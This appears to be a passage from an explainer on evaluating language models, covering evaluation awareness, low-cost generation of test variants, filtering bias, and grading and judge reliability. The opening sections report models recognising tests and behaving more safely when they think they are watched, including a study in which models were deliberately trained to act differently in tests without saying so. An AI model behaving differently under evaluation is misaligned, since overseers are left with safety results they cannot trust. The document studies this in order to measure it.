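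A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about whether it is being tested unprompted. To find out if it does, evaluators search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. The Astra system card gives rates of such remarks in two settings. OpenAI replayed 54,218 real tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent, and had each model produce a new final turn. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, used its own scenarios.

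| Setting | Model | Share of runs with stated awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Original Codex traffic | Several models | 0.76% |
| Replayed Codex tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| Replayed Codex tasks | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
| Apollo's scenarios, extra-high reasoning | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
| Apollo's scenarios, extra-high reasoning | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% |
| Apollo's scenarios, maximum reasoning | GPT-6 Astra | 50.6% |

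Awareness rates are much lower on some other tests. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), they stayed below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models, so no single figure describes how aware a model is. Counting only stated awareness also misses some cases. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Mythos 5 reports that rates of awareness are significant and that the model does not always put its awareness into words.

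### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Evidence is mixed on whether language models behave more safely when they recognise that they are being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, by Marius Hobbhahn, describes an experiment in which researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signals associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then said less often that it was being tested and misbehaved more, so its ordinary test results had probably looked too good. A forum post, *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3*, cites similar work by Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, which found that stated awareness of testing inflates the measured safety of newer open models. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which stated awareness had little effect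 on behaviour.

Part of the disagreement may come from treating all awareness of being tested as the same. According to *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, models may comply more readily with harmful prompts if they see no real consequences, which would make them look worse in tests than in use. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 points more often when it wrote in its reasoning that the user was testing its abilities than when it wrote that the user was testing its limits. The average effect across both cases could easily be near zero.

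A model may still behave differently in tests after mentions of the test are removed from its reasoning. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained models to add type hints, a kind of label in Python code, more often in tests than in normal use. They then resampled the reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of a test. The gap in type hint use between tests and normal use was still 7.0% in their main model and 65.3% in a smaller one. Because the models were deliberately trained to behave this way, the result shows that such a gap can persist but doesn't establish how common it is.

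### What realistic inputs have and have not fixed

Replaying real conversations is the most direct way to make a test realistic. OpenAI did this for GPT-5.4 Thinking, using recent user traffic with identifying details removed, and later for Astra, using staff tasks. When a judge model compared each replayed Astra run with the original, it mistook the replay for the real one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart.

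Astra had 53% fewer serious misbehaviour flags than GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks, and about 57% fewer on tasks where neither model mentioned a test. Stated awareness of being tested therefore does not explain Astra's better result, although unstated awareness still could.

Replayed conversations still contain other cues that they are tests. The earlier messages come from whichever model took part in the original conversation, and Li and colleagues found that the choice of model affects how much a transcript seems like a test. The effect persisted after they regenerated the last nine messages. Adding realistic detail to an invented scenario may not help much either. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that open models' awareness of being evaluated depended on whether the task was plausible, not on how realistic the scenario was.

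Realistic traffic also rarely reveals uncommon dangers. Astra received only 34 serious flags in 54,218 tasks, and staff coding work contains few of the situations that most worry safety researchers. Evaluators have to construct those situations, which makes them easier for the model to recognise as tests. Apollo judged that Astra's low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction, because the model showed so much awareness of being tested and testing lasted only three days.

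A clean test result can be much weaker evidence of safety if the model recognised that it was being tested. Suppose a model behaves safely in all 1,000 runs of a test. If the runs are independent and represent real use, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the rate of unsafe behaviour is below 0.3%. Now suppose the model recognised the test in 950 runs and would have behaved safely in those regardless of how it behaves elsewhere. Only the other 50 runs are informative, and from those the evaluator can conclude only that the rate is below 5.8%, at the same confidence. Models do not always mention that they have recognised a test, so the evaluator may not know how many runs, if any, are informative.

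## Generating test variants at low cost

Testing misspellings, dialects, pasted text, altered problems and reworded requests takes thousands of questions, and the questions do not stay useful for long. Cao, Hong and colleagues note in *Toward Generalizable Evaluation in the LLM Era* that accuracy on GSM8K rose from 74% to 95% within two years, and they consider it unsustainable to keep replacing such tests by hand. Evaluators have five main ways to make new questions.

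| Method | Rough cost per item | Source of the correct answer | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing rules | Almost nothing | The seed question | Typos, layout, option order, dialect grammar |
| Templates | Almost nothing once someone has written the template | A formula or program | New numbers, extra conditions, longer problems |
| Rewriting or new writing by a model | Under a cent for a paraphrase, up to $114 for a scientific task | The seed question, a source text or a program | Paraphrases, tone, dialect vocabulary, new questions |
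| Automated search for failures | The cost of every attempt, including rejected ones | Depends on how the search writes its items | Weaknesses that nobody thought to test |
| Collection from people | $8 to $430 or more | The writer or an expert | Real needs, real wording, new situations |

The methods work best together. For the homework helper in Glasgow, a few dozen pupils could write questions in their own words, a script could add typing errors, and a template could change the prices.

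Estimates of the cost of writing test items by hand are rough. *A2RBench* (2026), a benchmark of abstract reasoning puzzles, estimates that a school maths problem costs $8 to $12 and a visual puzzle that takes 30 to 60 minutes to design costs $25 to $50. Expert work costs far more. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's GDPval, a set of professional tasks from 44 occupations, cost $566,296 to build, or about $429 for each of 1,320 tasks. That estimate covers only experts' time reviewing the tasks, so the true cost was probably higher.

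### Templates and computed answers

A template is a question with blanks, plus a formula for the answer. For example, the question might be how many pencils someone has left after buying $n$ packs of $k$ pencils and giving away $g$ pencils. The formula is $nk - g$, so if Aisha buys 4 packs of 6 and gives away 5 pencils, she has 19 left.

If $n$ runs from 2 to 9, $k$ from 3 to 12 and $g$ from 1 to 5, and the template has 20 names, it yields 8 × 10 × 5 × 20 = 8,000 problems with known answers. The smallest purchase is six pencils and at most five are given away, so there are always enough. A careless choice of ranges would produce problems with negative answers.

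These 8,000 problems are far from 8,000 independent tests. They contain only 400 different sets of numbers, each repeated with 20 names, and all of them need one multiplication and one subtraction. A model that can do both will get nearly every problem right, while one that adds the pencils given away will get every problem wrong. If $m$ problems come from one template and $\rho$ is the correlation between a model's results on any two of them, they carry about as much information about word problems in general as

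$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent problems. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 8,000 problems are worth about 10. The same number spread over 100 different templates, with 80 problems each, would be worth about 900. An evaluator therefore gains much more from writing another template than from adding values to an old one. Extra values are still useful for a narrower question, such as whether a model fails more often on larger numbers.

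*DyVal* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) also randomizes the problem's structure. For an arithmetic problem, the program picks starting values from 1 to 10, combines them with random operations, and combines the results again until one value remains, which is the answer. It then describes each step in words. An evaluator can make the problem harder by adding layers of operations, giving each operation more inputs, or inserting irrelevant descriptions.

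The chance that the program produces the same problem twice is tiny. A problem with $d$ layers and $w$ inputs to each operation contains $L = w^{d-1}$ starting values and $M = (L-1)/(w-1)$ operations. If the program chooses each value from $n$ possibilities and each operation from $k$, the chance is

$$P = \frac{1}{k^{M}\, n^{L}}.$$

With six operations, ten values, four layers and two inputs per operation, the chance that two problems generated by DyVal are identical is about one in 28 trillion. A model can't memorise such a test, although two different problems may test the same skill. In 2023, several small models with large reported gains on existing benchmarks did poorly on DyVal, which suggested that their training data was poor or included questions similar to those in the benchmarks.

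Low average costs often come from this kind of repetition. *A2RBench* reports that each seed task, which a language model designs and checks in several stages, costs 19 cents. The average across all 1,054 tasks is only 1.6 cents because the program reuses rules that have passed the checks. If the seeds account for nearly all the spending, there are only about 90 of them.

### How a model-driven generator works

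In more automated systems, a language model writes the questions and feedback from other models decides what it writes next. Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2024), in *AutoBencher*, had GPT-4 search broad subjects such as economics for important topics that other models handled badly. Each run has six steps:

1. GPT-4 proposes five topics.
2. The program drops any topic whose Wikipedia article has fewer than 500,000 views, a rough test of importance.
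3. GPT-4 writes 50 questions and answers on each remaining topic with the relevant Wikipedia articles in front of it. For maths, it writes code that computes the answers.
4. Another model answers the questions without the articles or the code.
5. GPT-4 receives the list of topics with that model's accuracy on each, and proposes five more that should be harder. This repeats for eight rounds.
6. The program scores every topic using the results of all the models under test, then has GPT-4 write a larger set of questions on the best one.

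The score in the last step is

$$J = \text{novelty} + \text{difficulty} + 10 \times \text{separability}.$$

Difficulty is the error rate of the best model, and separability is the average distance between each model's accuracy and the mean accuracy. Novelty is high when the models rank differently on this topic than their results on existing tests would predict.

A run of up to 40 topics and 2,000 trial questions uses about 750,000 tokens, which cost about $15 at 2024 prices. At the same price per token, a 300-token paraphrase would cost about 0.6 cents.

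The best model got 44.0% of AutoBencher's history questions wrong, compared with 10.3% of human-written ones. The error rate was 25.7% when GPT-4 proposed topics without seeing earlier results, so the feedback made a large difference. Gemini Pro ranked 6th on average on existing economics tests but 16th on questions about Fordism, Henry Ford's system of mass production. These results show that the search worked, but they don't measure how much history or economics the models knew, because the search selected topics that produce results like these.

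Human checkers judged about 5% of AutoBencher's answers wrong. Some of the questions were also poor, such as one in the paper that asks for the carbon isotope "ratio of buried sedimentary organic matter below normal", which a geologist would struggle to interpret.

Newer systems put more effort into ensuring that the answers to generated questions are correct. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro to write multiple-choice questions from textbook chapters and Claude Opus 4.6 to check them. Gemini first writes a solution in which each step applies something from the chapter, then writes a question that this solution answers. Claude checks each step and confirms that the other options are wrong, which is easier than solving the problem from scratch. Gemini repairs faulty questions,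 and the system discards those that keep failing.

This produced 1,854 questions on machine learning and finance for $515, or 28 cents each. Experts found wrong answers in 3 of 202 randomly chosen questions. They needed about 24 minutes to check each question, which would cost $20 at $50 an hour. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 helped write the test and were also among the 12 models that took it, which may have helped or harmed their scores.

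Rejected items can also account for most of the cost. *EnactToM* (2026), a test of whether agents can take account of what others know, reports that generating a task cost 74 cents, but each task kept cost $9.70 because only about one in 13 passed all the filters. Tasks that require real analysis cost even more. In *AutoSciBench* (2026), which generates scientific problems, each question cost $22 to $58 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $110 to $114 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the money went on building each task and running the analysis that solves it.

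On average, models solved 66.2% of the questions written by Opus 4.8 and 75.4% of those written by GPT-5.6 Sol. *AutoSciBench* concludes that Opus is the more cost-effective writer of challenging tasks, but questions with wrong or unclear answers also lower scores. *BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared models as test writers and found that the share of unusable questions ranged from 3.5% for GPT-5 mini to 14.1% for Qwen3-Next.

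Zheng and colleagues also measured discrimination, the tendency of models that do well overall to get a particular question right. Models that wrote more unusable questions had lower discrimination even on their questions that passed the checks (a correlation of −0.62). Zheng and colleagues infer that many question sets look hard because they are flawed. That is plausible, but the correlation rests on six models, and without GPT-5 mini it shrinks to about −0.15. How well a model answered questions only modestly predicted how well it wrote them (a correlation of 0.37), so an evaluator should have several models write a small batch of questions instead of choosing the model with the best benchmark scores.

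### The bias from keeping only failures

Kelly and colleagues kept only seeds that at least one of five models had failed, so scores on Humanity's First Exam overstate how often models fail on easy questions. In the extreme case, a generator keeps only the 50 questions that one model got wrong out of 1,000 sound drafts, and that model scores 0% on the finished test. The 50 questions show that weaknesses exist and may help a developer fix them, but they don't show how common such failures are. Some of the wrong answers may be chance errors, which the evaluator can find by running each question again.

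*Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) shows how much information can be lost when test questions are kept only if they draw out bias. Its generator was set to collect 50 such questions per model for a given attribute, such as race or sex. GPT-4.1 mini gave biased answers less often, so the generator sometimes had fewer than 50 questions for it after 20 rounds. Questions found with a small Qwen model made up the difference, so the finished set doesn't show that GPT-4.1 mini was less biased. The generator also dropped many relevant, well-written questions only because they had not drawn out bias.

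A filtered test may also be hard only for the model used to filter it. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) studied multiple-choice questions from a judicial exam that models can often answer from the options alone. Removing the questions that one model could guess this way left 67.8% of the set. When shown only the options for the remaining questions, that model scored 20.4%, which is below chance, but GPT-5.6 still scored 51.5%.

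Filtering can also change how models rank. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered four test sets with each of 18 older models in turn. The ranking depended on which model was used as the filter, and models built on the same base as the filter lost the most. The filtered sets also contained a higher share of questions on which human annotators had disagreed, so the comparisons depended heavily on the most disputed answers.

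Using a panel of models reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. Suppose a question stays in the test only if fewer than half of four models answer it correctly. If exactly one of the other three gets it right, the question stays if model A gets it wrong and is removed if A gets it right. A's influence on the selection can therefore lower its own score on the finished test but never raise it.

Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, simulated panels from stored results to measure how many points a model loses by voting on the panel that selects a benchmark's questions. On the programming benchmark BigCodeBench, a model lost 4.07 points by voting on a panel of 8 and 0.39 points on a panel of 96. Under the rule used to build MMLU-Pro, which removed questions that more than half of eight models answered correctly, the loss on MMLU was 6.48 points with 8 models and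 1.03 with 64. Models that had not voted also lost points if closely related models were on the panel. When half of an eight-model panel on BigCodeBench came from one model family, the family's other members lost 0.66 points.

Four of the eight models used to filter questions for MMLU-Pro came from the Llama 2 line. Li ranked 154 models on all the MMLU questions and again on only the questions that were kept, and found 36 pairs that clearly changed places. In each pair, the model that fell behind was a descendant of Llama 2. A later human review also removed questions, so the filtering models may not be the only cause. Among 35 unrelated models that scored clearly above guessing, the ranking changed no more than it does between random sets of questions.

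To estimate how often a model fails, the evaluator can set aside a random sample of the generator's draft questions before any model's failures influence the selection. The sample should go through the same checks for faulty questions, but valid questions should stay in the test whether models pass or fail them. If a model fails 15 of 300 such questions, its failure rate on the generator's questions is about 5%, with a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 8%. The evaluator can use the failures found by the search to diagnose what goes wrong. The random sample represents only what the generator tends to write, so predicting how often a model will fail for users requires a random sample of their messages or of a good substitute.

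If a panel of models has filtered the test, Li recommends naming the models and the voting rule, and reporting results for those models and related ones separately. Evaluators should also keep the rejected questions so that others can see what the filter removed.

### Covering combinations

A message can be misspelt, bilingual and full of pasted text at once. Varying six aspects of a message at three levels each gives $3^6 = 729$ combinations, and asking 50 questions for each would require 36,450 answers. An orthogonal array reduces the number of combinations to test. It is a table of settings in which, for any two aspects, every pair of levels appears equally often. The following example covers four aspects in nine rows instead of 81.

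| Row | Spelling | Language | Pasted text | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clean | English | None | 1 |
| 2 | Clean | Spanish | One page | 3 |
| 3 | Clean | Mixed | Ten pages | 6 |
| 4 | Light typos | English | One page | 6 |
| 5 | Light typos | Spanish | Ten pages | 1 |
| 6 | Light typos | Mixed | None | 3 |
| 7 | Heavy typos | English | Ten pages | 3 |
| 8 | Heavy typos | Spanish | None | 6 |
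| 9 | Heavy typos | Mixed | One page | 1 |

For six aspects with three levels each, 18 rows are enough. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists an 18-row array for seven three-level aspects and one two-level aspect, and the evaluator can leave out unneeded columns. Six aspects form 15 pairs, each with nine combinations of levels, and the array contains each of these 135 combinations twice. With 50 questions per row, the test needs 900 answers.

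The array misses most combinations of three or more levels. In the nine-row example, every pair of heavy typos, Spanish, and ten pages of pasted text appears in some row, but no row contains all three. Any three aspects in the 18-row array have 27 combinations of levels, so at least nine are missing.

Testing only pairs of factors is often an acceptable risk in conventional software. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that one or two factors cause most failures, and that all or nearly all failures involve no more than six. In *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010) describe a NASA application in which single values triggered 67% of failures. Tests of all pairs would have caught 93%, and tests of all three-way combinations 98%. They warn that in other systems, testing pairs may miss 10% to 40% or more of the faults, which is too many where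 failure would be very serious. Evaluators can instead use larger tables, called covering arrays, that include every combination of levels for any three to six factors at least once.

These figures may not carry over to language models. A software fault usually appears every time its conditions occur, so one test is enough to reveal it. But typos and Spanish together might lower a model's accuracy from 80% to 70%. The 18-row test has only 100 answers for each pair of levels, so the sampling error is about four points, and a 10-point drop would be hard to distinguish from chance.

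The evaluator also cannot tell from a low score in one row what caused it. Describing the separate effects of six three-level aspects takes 12 numbers, and describing the extra effects of all their pairs takes another 60, but the test yields only 18 row averages. To find the cause, the evaluator should rerun the same questions with one aspect at a time returned to its clean level. It also makes sense to add any combination that is common in the logs but missing from the array, such as Spanish with heavy typos and pasted text.

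*Search-based Selection of Metamorphic Relations for Optimized Robustness Testing* (2025) used genetic algorithms, which repeatedly mix and alter the most successful candidates, to find combinations of text edits that reveal many failures at low cost. Three edits were especially effective: changing how characters look, replacing words with similar ones, and adding similar words.

### Measuring sameness in generated text

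A language model asked to write 1,000 questions, each as a different user, may write most of them in the same tidy style. Romanou and colleagues suspected a related problem when GPT-4o's paraphrases lowered other models' scores so little.

The most direct evidence comes from *LLM-Based Robustness Testing of Microservice Applications* (2026), in which language models wrote tests for applications made up of many small services. With one prompt, all the models produced identical tests. For an application with 14 known ways to fail, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B's combined tests from three different prompts covered all 14, while the combined tests from three models using the best single prompt covered only 64%. Such tests are much more constrained than conversation, so the result may exaggerate how similar models' other writing is. It is still a good reason to vary the prompt before paying for a second model.

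An evaluator can vary the tests by giving the writer a different situation, type of user and real example message for each batch. Quotas also help. The generator in *BenchBench* counts the questions for each topic, format and difficulty level after every batch, then requests more where there are too few. In the prompt, Islam and colleagues list the questions already accepted from a chapter, with an instruction not to repeat them.

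One way to measure the spread across topics is normalised entropy. If $p_i$ is the share of questions on topic $i$ and there are $N$ topics,

$$E = -\frac{1}{\log N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \log p_i.$$

The evenness score is 1 if every topic has the same number of questions and 0 if all the questions are on one topic. With four topics, a split of 85%, 5%, 5% and 5% scores 0.42. Islam and colleagues' machine-learning test scored 0.98, compared with 0.81 for the machine-learning questions in MMLU-Pro and 0.68 for those in Humanity's Last Exam. The Humanity's Last Exam score comes from only 21 questions, too few to cover many topics evenly. If a product's users mostly ask about two topics, the evaluator should compare the test's topic shares with those in the product's logs instead of aiming for an even spread.

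Entropy doesn't detect repetition within a topic, since 25 copies of one question on each of four topics would score 1. For that, evaluators convert each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculate the cosine similarity of every pair:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}.$$

A similarity near 1 means that two questions are close in meaning. Islam and colleagues delete questions until no pair from the same chapter has a similarity above a set limit. The evaluator can also compare the average similarity of the generated messages with that of real messages on the same subject. If the average is much higher for the generated messages, they are too alike.

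An automatic similarity limit can delete the wrong items. "Pencils are 3 for £2" and "Pencils are 2 for £3" have almost the same wording and would probably score close to 1, but an evaluator needs both to test whether the change affects a model's answer. Questions about pencils and bus fares may look different but require the same calculation. It is therefore safer to remove near-duplicates from the seed questions before making variants, and to record which template or seed each item came from.

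## Checking the variants and the grading

Suppose a model answers the pencil question correctly and is then marked wrong on a variant. The model may have made a mistake, but a faulty variant or a faulty grader would produce the same score. In each row below, the grader compares the reply with the original answer, £8, and marks the reply wrong.

| Variant | Reply | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| If three pencils cost £2, what would a dozen come to? | £6 | The model miscalculated |
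| If three pencils cost £2 each, what would a dozen come to? | £24 | The variant changed the question |
| If three pencils cost £2, what would a dozen come to? | Eight pounds | The grader accepted only "£8" |

### Filtering paraphrases

Faghih and colleagues, who found that paraphrasing changed many individual results, checked their paraphrases in four steps:

1. A program counted the words that each paraphrase shared with the original and divided by the length of the shorter text. It kept only paraphrases that scored below 0.8.
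2. A judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, decided whether the two questions had the same meaning and were interchangeable.
3. A smaller model tested whether each question followed from the other. This is called two-way entailment, and the threshold was 0.75.
4. Five people reviewed about 1,250 pairs and decided whether the two questions "ask the exact same thing".

The first step removes near-copies, which would make a model look steadier than it is, but doesn't check meaning. The third step tests whether the original and the paraphrase each follow from the other, because a paraphrase can lose a condition. A paraphrase that leaves out "with 25% off orders above £5" still follows from the original, but the original doesn't follow from the paraphrase.

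The human reviewers agreed with the automatic checks in 92% to 98% of cases.

| Test | Pairs reviewed | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 232 | 98.0% |
| SimpleQA | 460 | 96.9% |
| MATH-500 | 180 | 94.6% |
| GSM8K | 380 | 92.4% |

If these pairs had all passed the automatic checks, the reviewers rejected 7.6% of the GSM8K paraphrases. GPT-4.1's average accuracy on GSM8K fell by 4.3 points across all wordings, so faulty paraphrases could account for the whole loss. Its accuracy fell by only 0.4 points when Faghih and colleagues took the most common result for each question. We would expect this smaller drop if most questions had at most one or two bad paraphrases, because the good ones would outnumber them, but occasional mistakes by the model would have the same effect.

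GPT-4.1-mini also wrote the paraphrases, so it may have overlooked its own errors when judging them. Faghih and colleagues therefore repeated the GSM8K analysis with a second judge that also had to approve each paraphrase. With GPT-5 as the second judge, agreement with the reviewers rose to about 97.7%. The table shows how often the result on the original wording differed from the most common result.

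| Model | GPT-4.1-mini alone | With GPT-5.4-mini | With GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.09% | 2.67% | 1.98% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 2.66% | 2.18% | 1.35% |
| GPT-4o | 2.88% | 2.69% | 2.08% |
| Llama 3 8B | 13.68% | 12.62% | 13.10% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 17.70% | 19.15% | 18.78% |

Faghih and colleagues conclude that their findings do not depend on the filter. This holds for the small models, but adding GPT-5 to the filter removed between a quarter and a half of the mismatches for the three GPT models. A strong model answers nearly every sound version of an easy question correctly, so faulty versions make up a larger share of its apparent failures. GPT-5.4-mini rejected more paraphrases than GPT-5, leaving an average of 4.4 per question rather than 7.3, but GPT-5 removed more of the GPT models' mismatches.

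### Checking that the answer key still applies

Romanou and colleagues used a different standard for Brittlebench. A variant passed if the original answer was still correct and the text still contained everything needed to reach it. This standard suits misspelt text, which can look very different from the original and still have the same answer.

They focused on the four riskiest changes: typos, deleted short words, merged words and split words. They used GPT-5 to check 100 samples of each change on each of six tests (2,400 in all), and it classified 99.8% as preserving the essential information. The five failures involved text such as "greater than", where a small change can alter the logic, or a missing "of" or "to" that left the relation between two quantities unclear.

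The true failure rate may be higher than 0.2%. Three experts labelled 35 samples of each combination, and their labels matched GPT-5's in 94% of cases. GPT-5 rejected almost none of the variants, so if the 94% refers to the basic yes-or-no judgement, the experts must have rejected about 6% of them. The experts also disagreed with one another in about 11% of cases.

Both studies showed reviewers the original and the variant together. Reading "pencils" first makes "pencisl" easy to understand, but a reader who sees only the variant may not understand it. A stricter check is to give some variants, without the originals, to people who could solve the original questions, then compare their answers with the key. Graduate-level science questions require experts, so this check may be affordable only for a small sample.

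### How much faulty variants can add

Suppose that a model's result flips on 8% of variants, and that 5% of the variants are faulty. If $F$ is the measured flip rate, $e$ the share of faulty variants and $h$ the flip rate on those, the flip rate on sound variants is

$$f = \frac{F - eh}{1 - e}.$$

The effect of the faulty variants depends on how often they cause a flip.

| Flip rate on faulty variants | Share of all flips they cause | Flip rate on sound variants |
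|---|---|---|
| 100% | 63% | 3.2% |
| 50% | 31% | 5.8% |
| 8% | 5% | 8.0% |

In the worst case, faulty variants cause five of the eight percentage points, and the model is much steadier than it appears on the test. The first row is the most accurate for a strong model, which usually answers the altered question correctly and is then graded against the wrong answer key.

The more variants a question has, the more likely it is that at least one is faulty. If each variant independently has a 5% chance of being faulty, about 34% of questions with eight variants will have at least one bad one. This affects all-correct accuracy more than averages or majority results, because one faulty variant is enough to fail a question.

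### When rigid grading looks like sensitivity

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from the grading. They tested seven models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2 7B, Gemma 2 9B, Ministral 8B, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The questions came from six benchmarks, though three of the models could not handle the long texts in one of them. Each benchmark had 12 prompt templates, which varied the instructions and layout but kept the question the same.

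For multiple choice, the rigid method compared the probabilities a model assigned to the listed options instead of grading a written answer. That can fail when the template asks for a full sentence such as "I have chosen option B". For NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, the rigid method counted shared words, so "Fifty years" got only half marks against "50 years". Hua and colleagues compared these methods with a judge model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was given the question, the correct answer and the reply.

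On ARC-Challenge, a school science test, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under rigid scoring. The standard deviation was 28 points under rigid scoring and 0.5 points with the judge. The paper gives the range with the judge as 17 points, but that is impossible with such a small standard deviation, so the intended figure is probably 1.7.

Model rankings also became steadier. The middle columns below show the average correlation between rankings under different templates, where 1 means identical rankings. The last column comes from a separate check in which people graded one model's answers to 50 questions per test under all 12 templates.

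| Test | Ranking correlation, rigid grading | Ranking correlation, judge model | Questions with the same result on all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA | not available | 0.81 | 88% |

The grader does not have to be a language model. On MATH, the rigid method simplified expressions and checked whether they were mathematically equivalent. Its rankings were as stable as the language model judge's.

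Older models showed the same effect. For Llama 2 7B, switching to a judge cut the standard deviation from 14.1 to 1.8 points and raised average accuracy from 37% to 56%. Some of the very large spreads reported for models of that generation may therefore be partly due to graders missing correct answers.

### How much of the objection survives

In the same study, some flips remained even when humans graded the answers. The result changed between templates at least once for 27% of questions across the six tests, and for 48% of questions on GPQA Diamond. Hua and colleagues read these figures as evidence that templates matter little, which is reasonable for average scores but not for individual questions.

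Two figures in the last column need care. The MATH templates also used different worked examples, so wording alone may not have caused all the changes. The 88% for SimpleQA probably includes many questions that the model, GPT-4.1-mini, got wrong every time, since it answered only 15.7% of SimpleQA questions correctly in Faghih and colleagues' study.

Faghih and colleagues later studied answers that the models wrote freely. For factual questions, they used four judge models and accepted a grade only if at least three agreed, including both GPT judges. For maths, their program treated equivalent forms such as 0.25 and 1/4 as the same answer. They still found that many individual results changed with the wording. They reworded the question itself, while Hua and colleagues changed the text around it, so the two studies do not contradict each other.

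The objection is therefore strong when applied to large swings in average scores or rankings under rigid grading, but it does not explain the changes on individual questions, which appear even when people grade the answers.

### Separating unreadable answers from wrong ones

Many test scripts extract a final answer from a longer reply. Romanou and colleagues told models to put the chosen letter inside an answer tag, and their script read only the tag's contents. When their prompts included worked examples, putting quotation marks around the prompt cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 33.1% to 10.7%. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so poor reasoning alone is unlikely to explain the drop, and many replies probably had no answer the script could read.

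Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, studied this problem in models that revise their own answers, and an evaluator can apply their method to variants. It splits the change in accuracy into three parts:

$$\Delta = \Delta_{\text{readable}} + R - L.$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{readable}}$ is the change from questions where the script could read both replies. $R$ is the share of questions where the reply to the seed was unreadable and the reply to the variant was correct, and $L$ is the share where the reply to the seed was correct and the reply to the variant was unreadable.

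Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 seed questions right and 740 of the variants. Where both replies in a pair are readable, 45 answers go from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right, a net loss of 25. Another 40 go from correct to unreadable and 5 from unreadable to correct, a net loss of 35. Unreadable replies therefore account for 35 of the 60-answer drop.

Chen and colleagues found that such effects were larger than changes in the answers themselves wherever unreadable replies were common. To test the explanation, they kept the reasoning a model had already written and forced the model to state a final answer in a permitted format. Across 14 combinations of model and task, this closed a median of 71% of the gap between the total change and the change among readable pairs. The rest of the gap shows that an unreadable reply can also hide a real change of answer.

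Whether to count an unreadable reply as a failure depends on the product. A missing tag may break software that expects one, but a pupil who reads "Eight pounds" still gets the right answer. A reply that reached the length limit before giving an answer is a failure in both cases, unless the product would have allowed more text.

### How reliable judge models are

A judge model can replace rigid grading, but its verdicts can also depend on how its instructions are worded. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 judge models on 880 items that people had already labelled. For each item, the study gave the judge two instructions meant to be equivalent, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" It also gave each instruction twice to measure how often the verdict changed without rewording.

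The last column shows how much less often verdicts agreed between two wordings of a request than between two identical requests. It excludes results from judges whose own verdicts agreed less than 90% of the time on the task.

| Task | Loss of agreement from rewording |
|---|---|
| Rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Deciding whether a statement is true | 5.7 points |
| Choosing the better of two replies | 4.5 points |
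| Choosing the more relevant of two passages | 3.4 points |

Bellibatlu and colleagues considered two points the smallest important loss. After they allowed for similarities between judges from the same company, only the first two losses were clearly above that threshold. The loss fell to 7.4 points when they reduced the coherence scale to high or low, so an evaluator who needs only a pass or fail should ask for that instead of a five-point rating.

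These figures may overstate the problem for ordinary answer checking. The judges had to determine whether a statement was true without an answer key, which is harder than comparing a reply with one. The study also included no OpenAI judges. No independent reviewer checked that the paired instructions called for the same judgement. Such a check matters because in an earlier version of the benchmark, one instruction was to say whether a text contained errors, so "yes" meant the opposite of what it meant elsewhere. As a result, judges that were right both times appeared inconsistent. The researchers withdrew that version and rebuilt the benchmark.

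*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) found larger effects in a smaller study of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini as judges. Two wordings of the judging instruction led to different majority verdicts in 5 of 20 cases. The 20 cases come from only ten questions, each put to both judges, so the 25% rate is very uncertain.

The main experiment used 29 pairs of replies, and each judge compared every pair 50 times. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict. Turning off random word choice reduced this to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The order of the replies also varied between trials, so some of the changes may reflect a preference for the first reply. The two judges' majority verdicts agreed on 22 of the 29 pairs. Yagubyan chose replies of similar quality, so comparing them is harder than checking £6 against £8.

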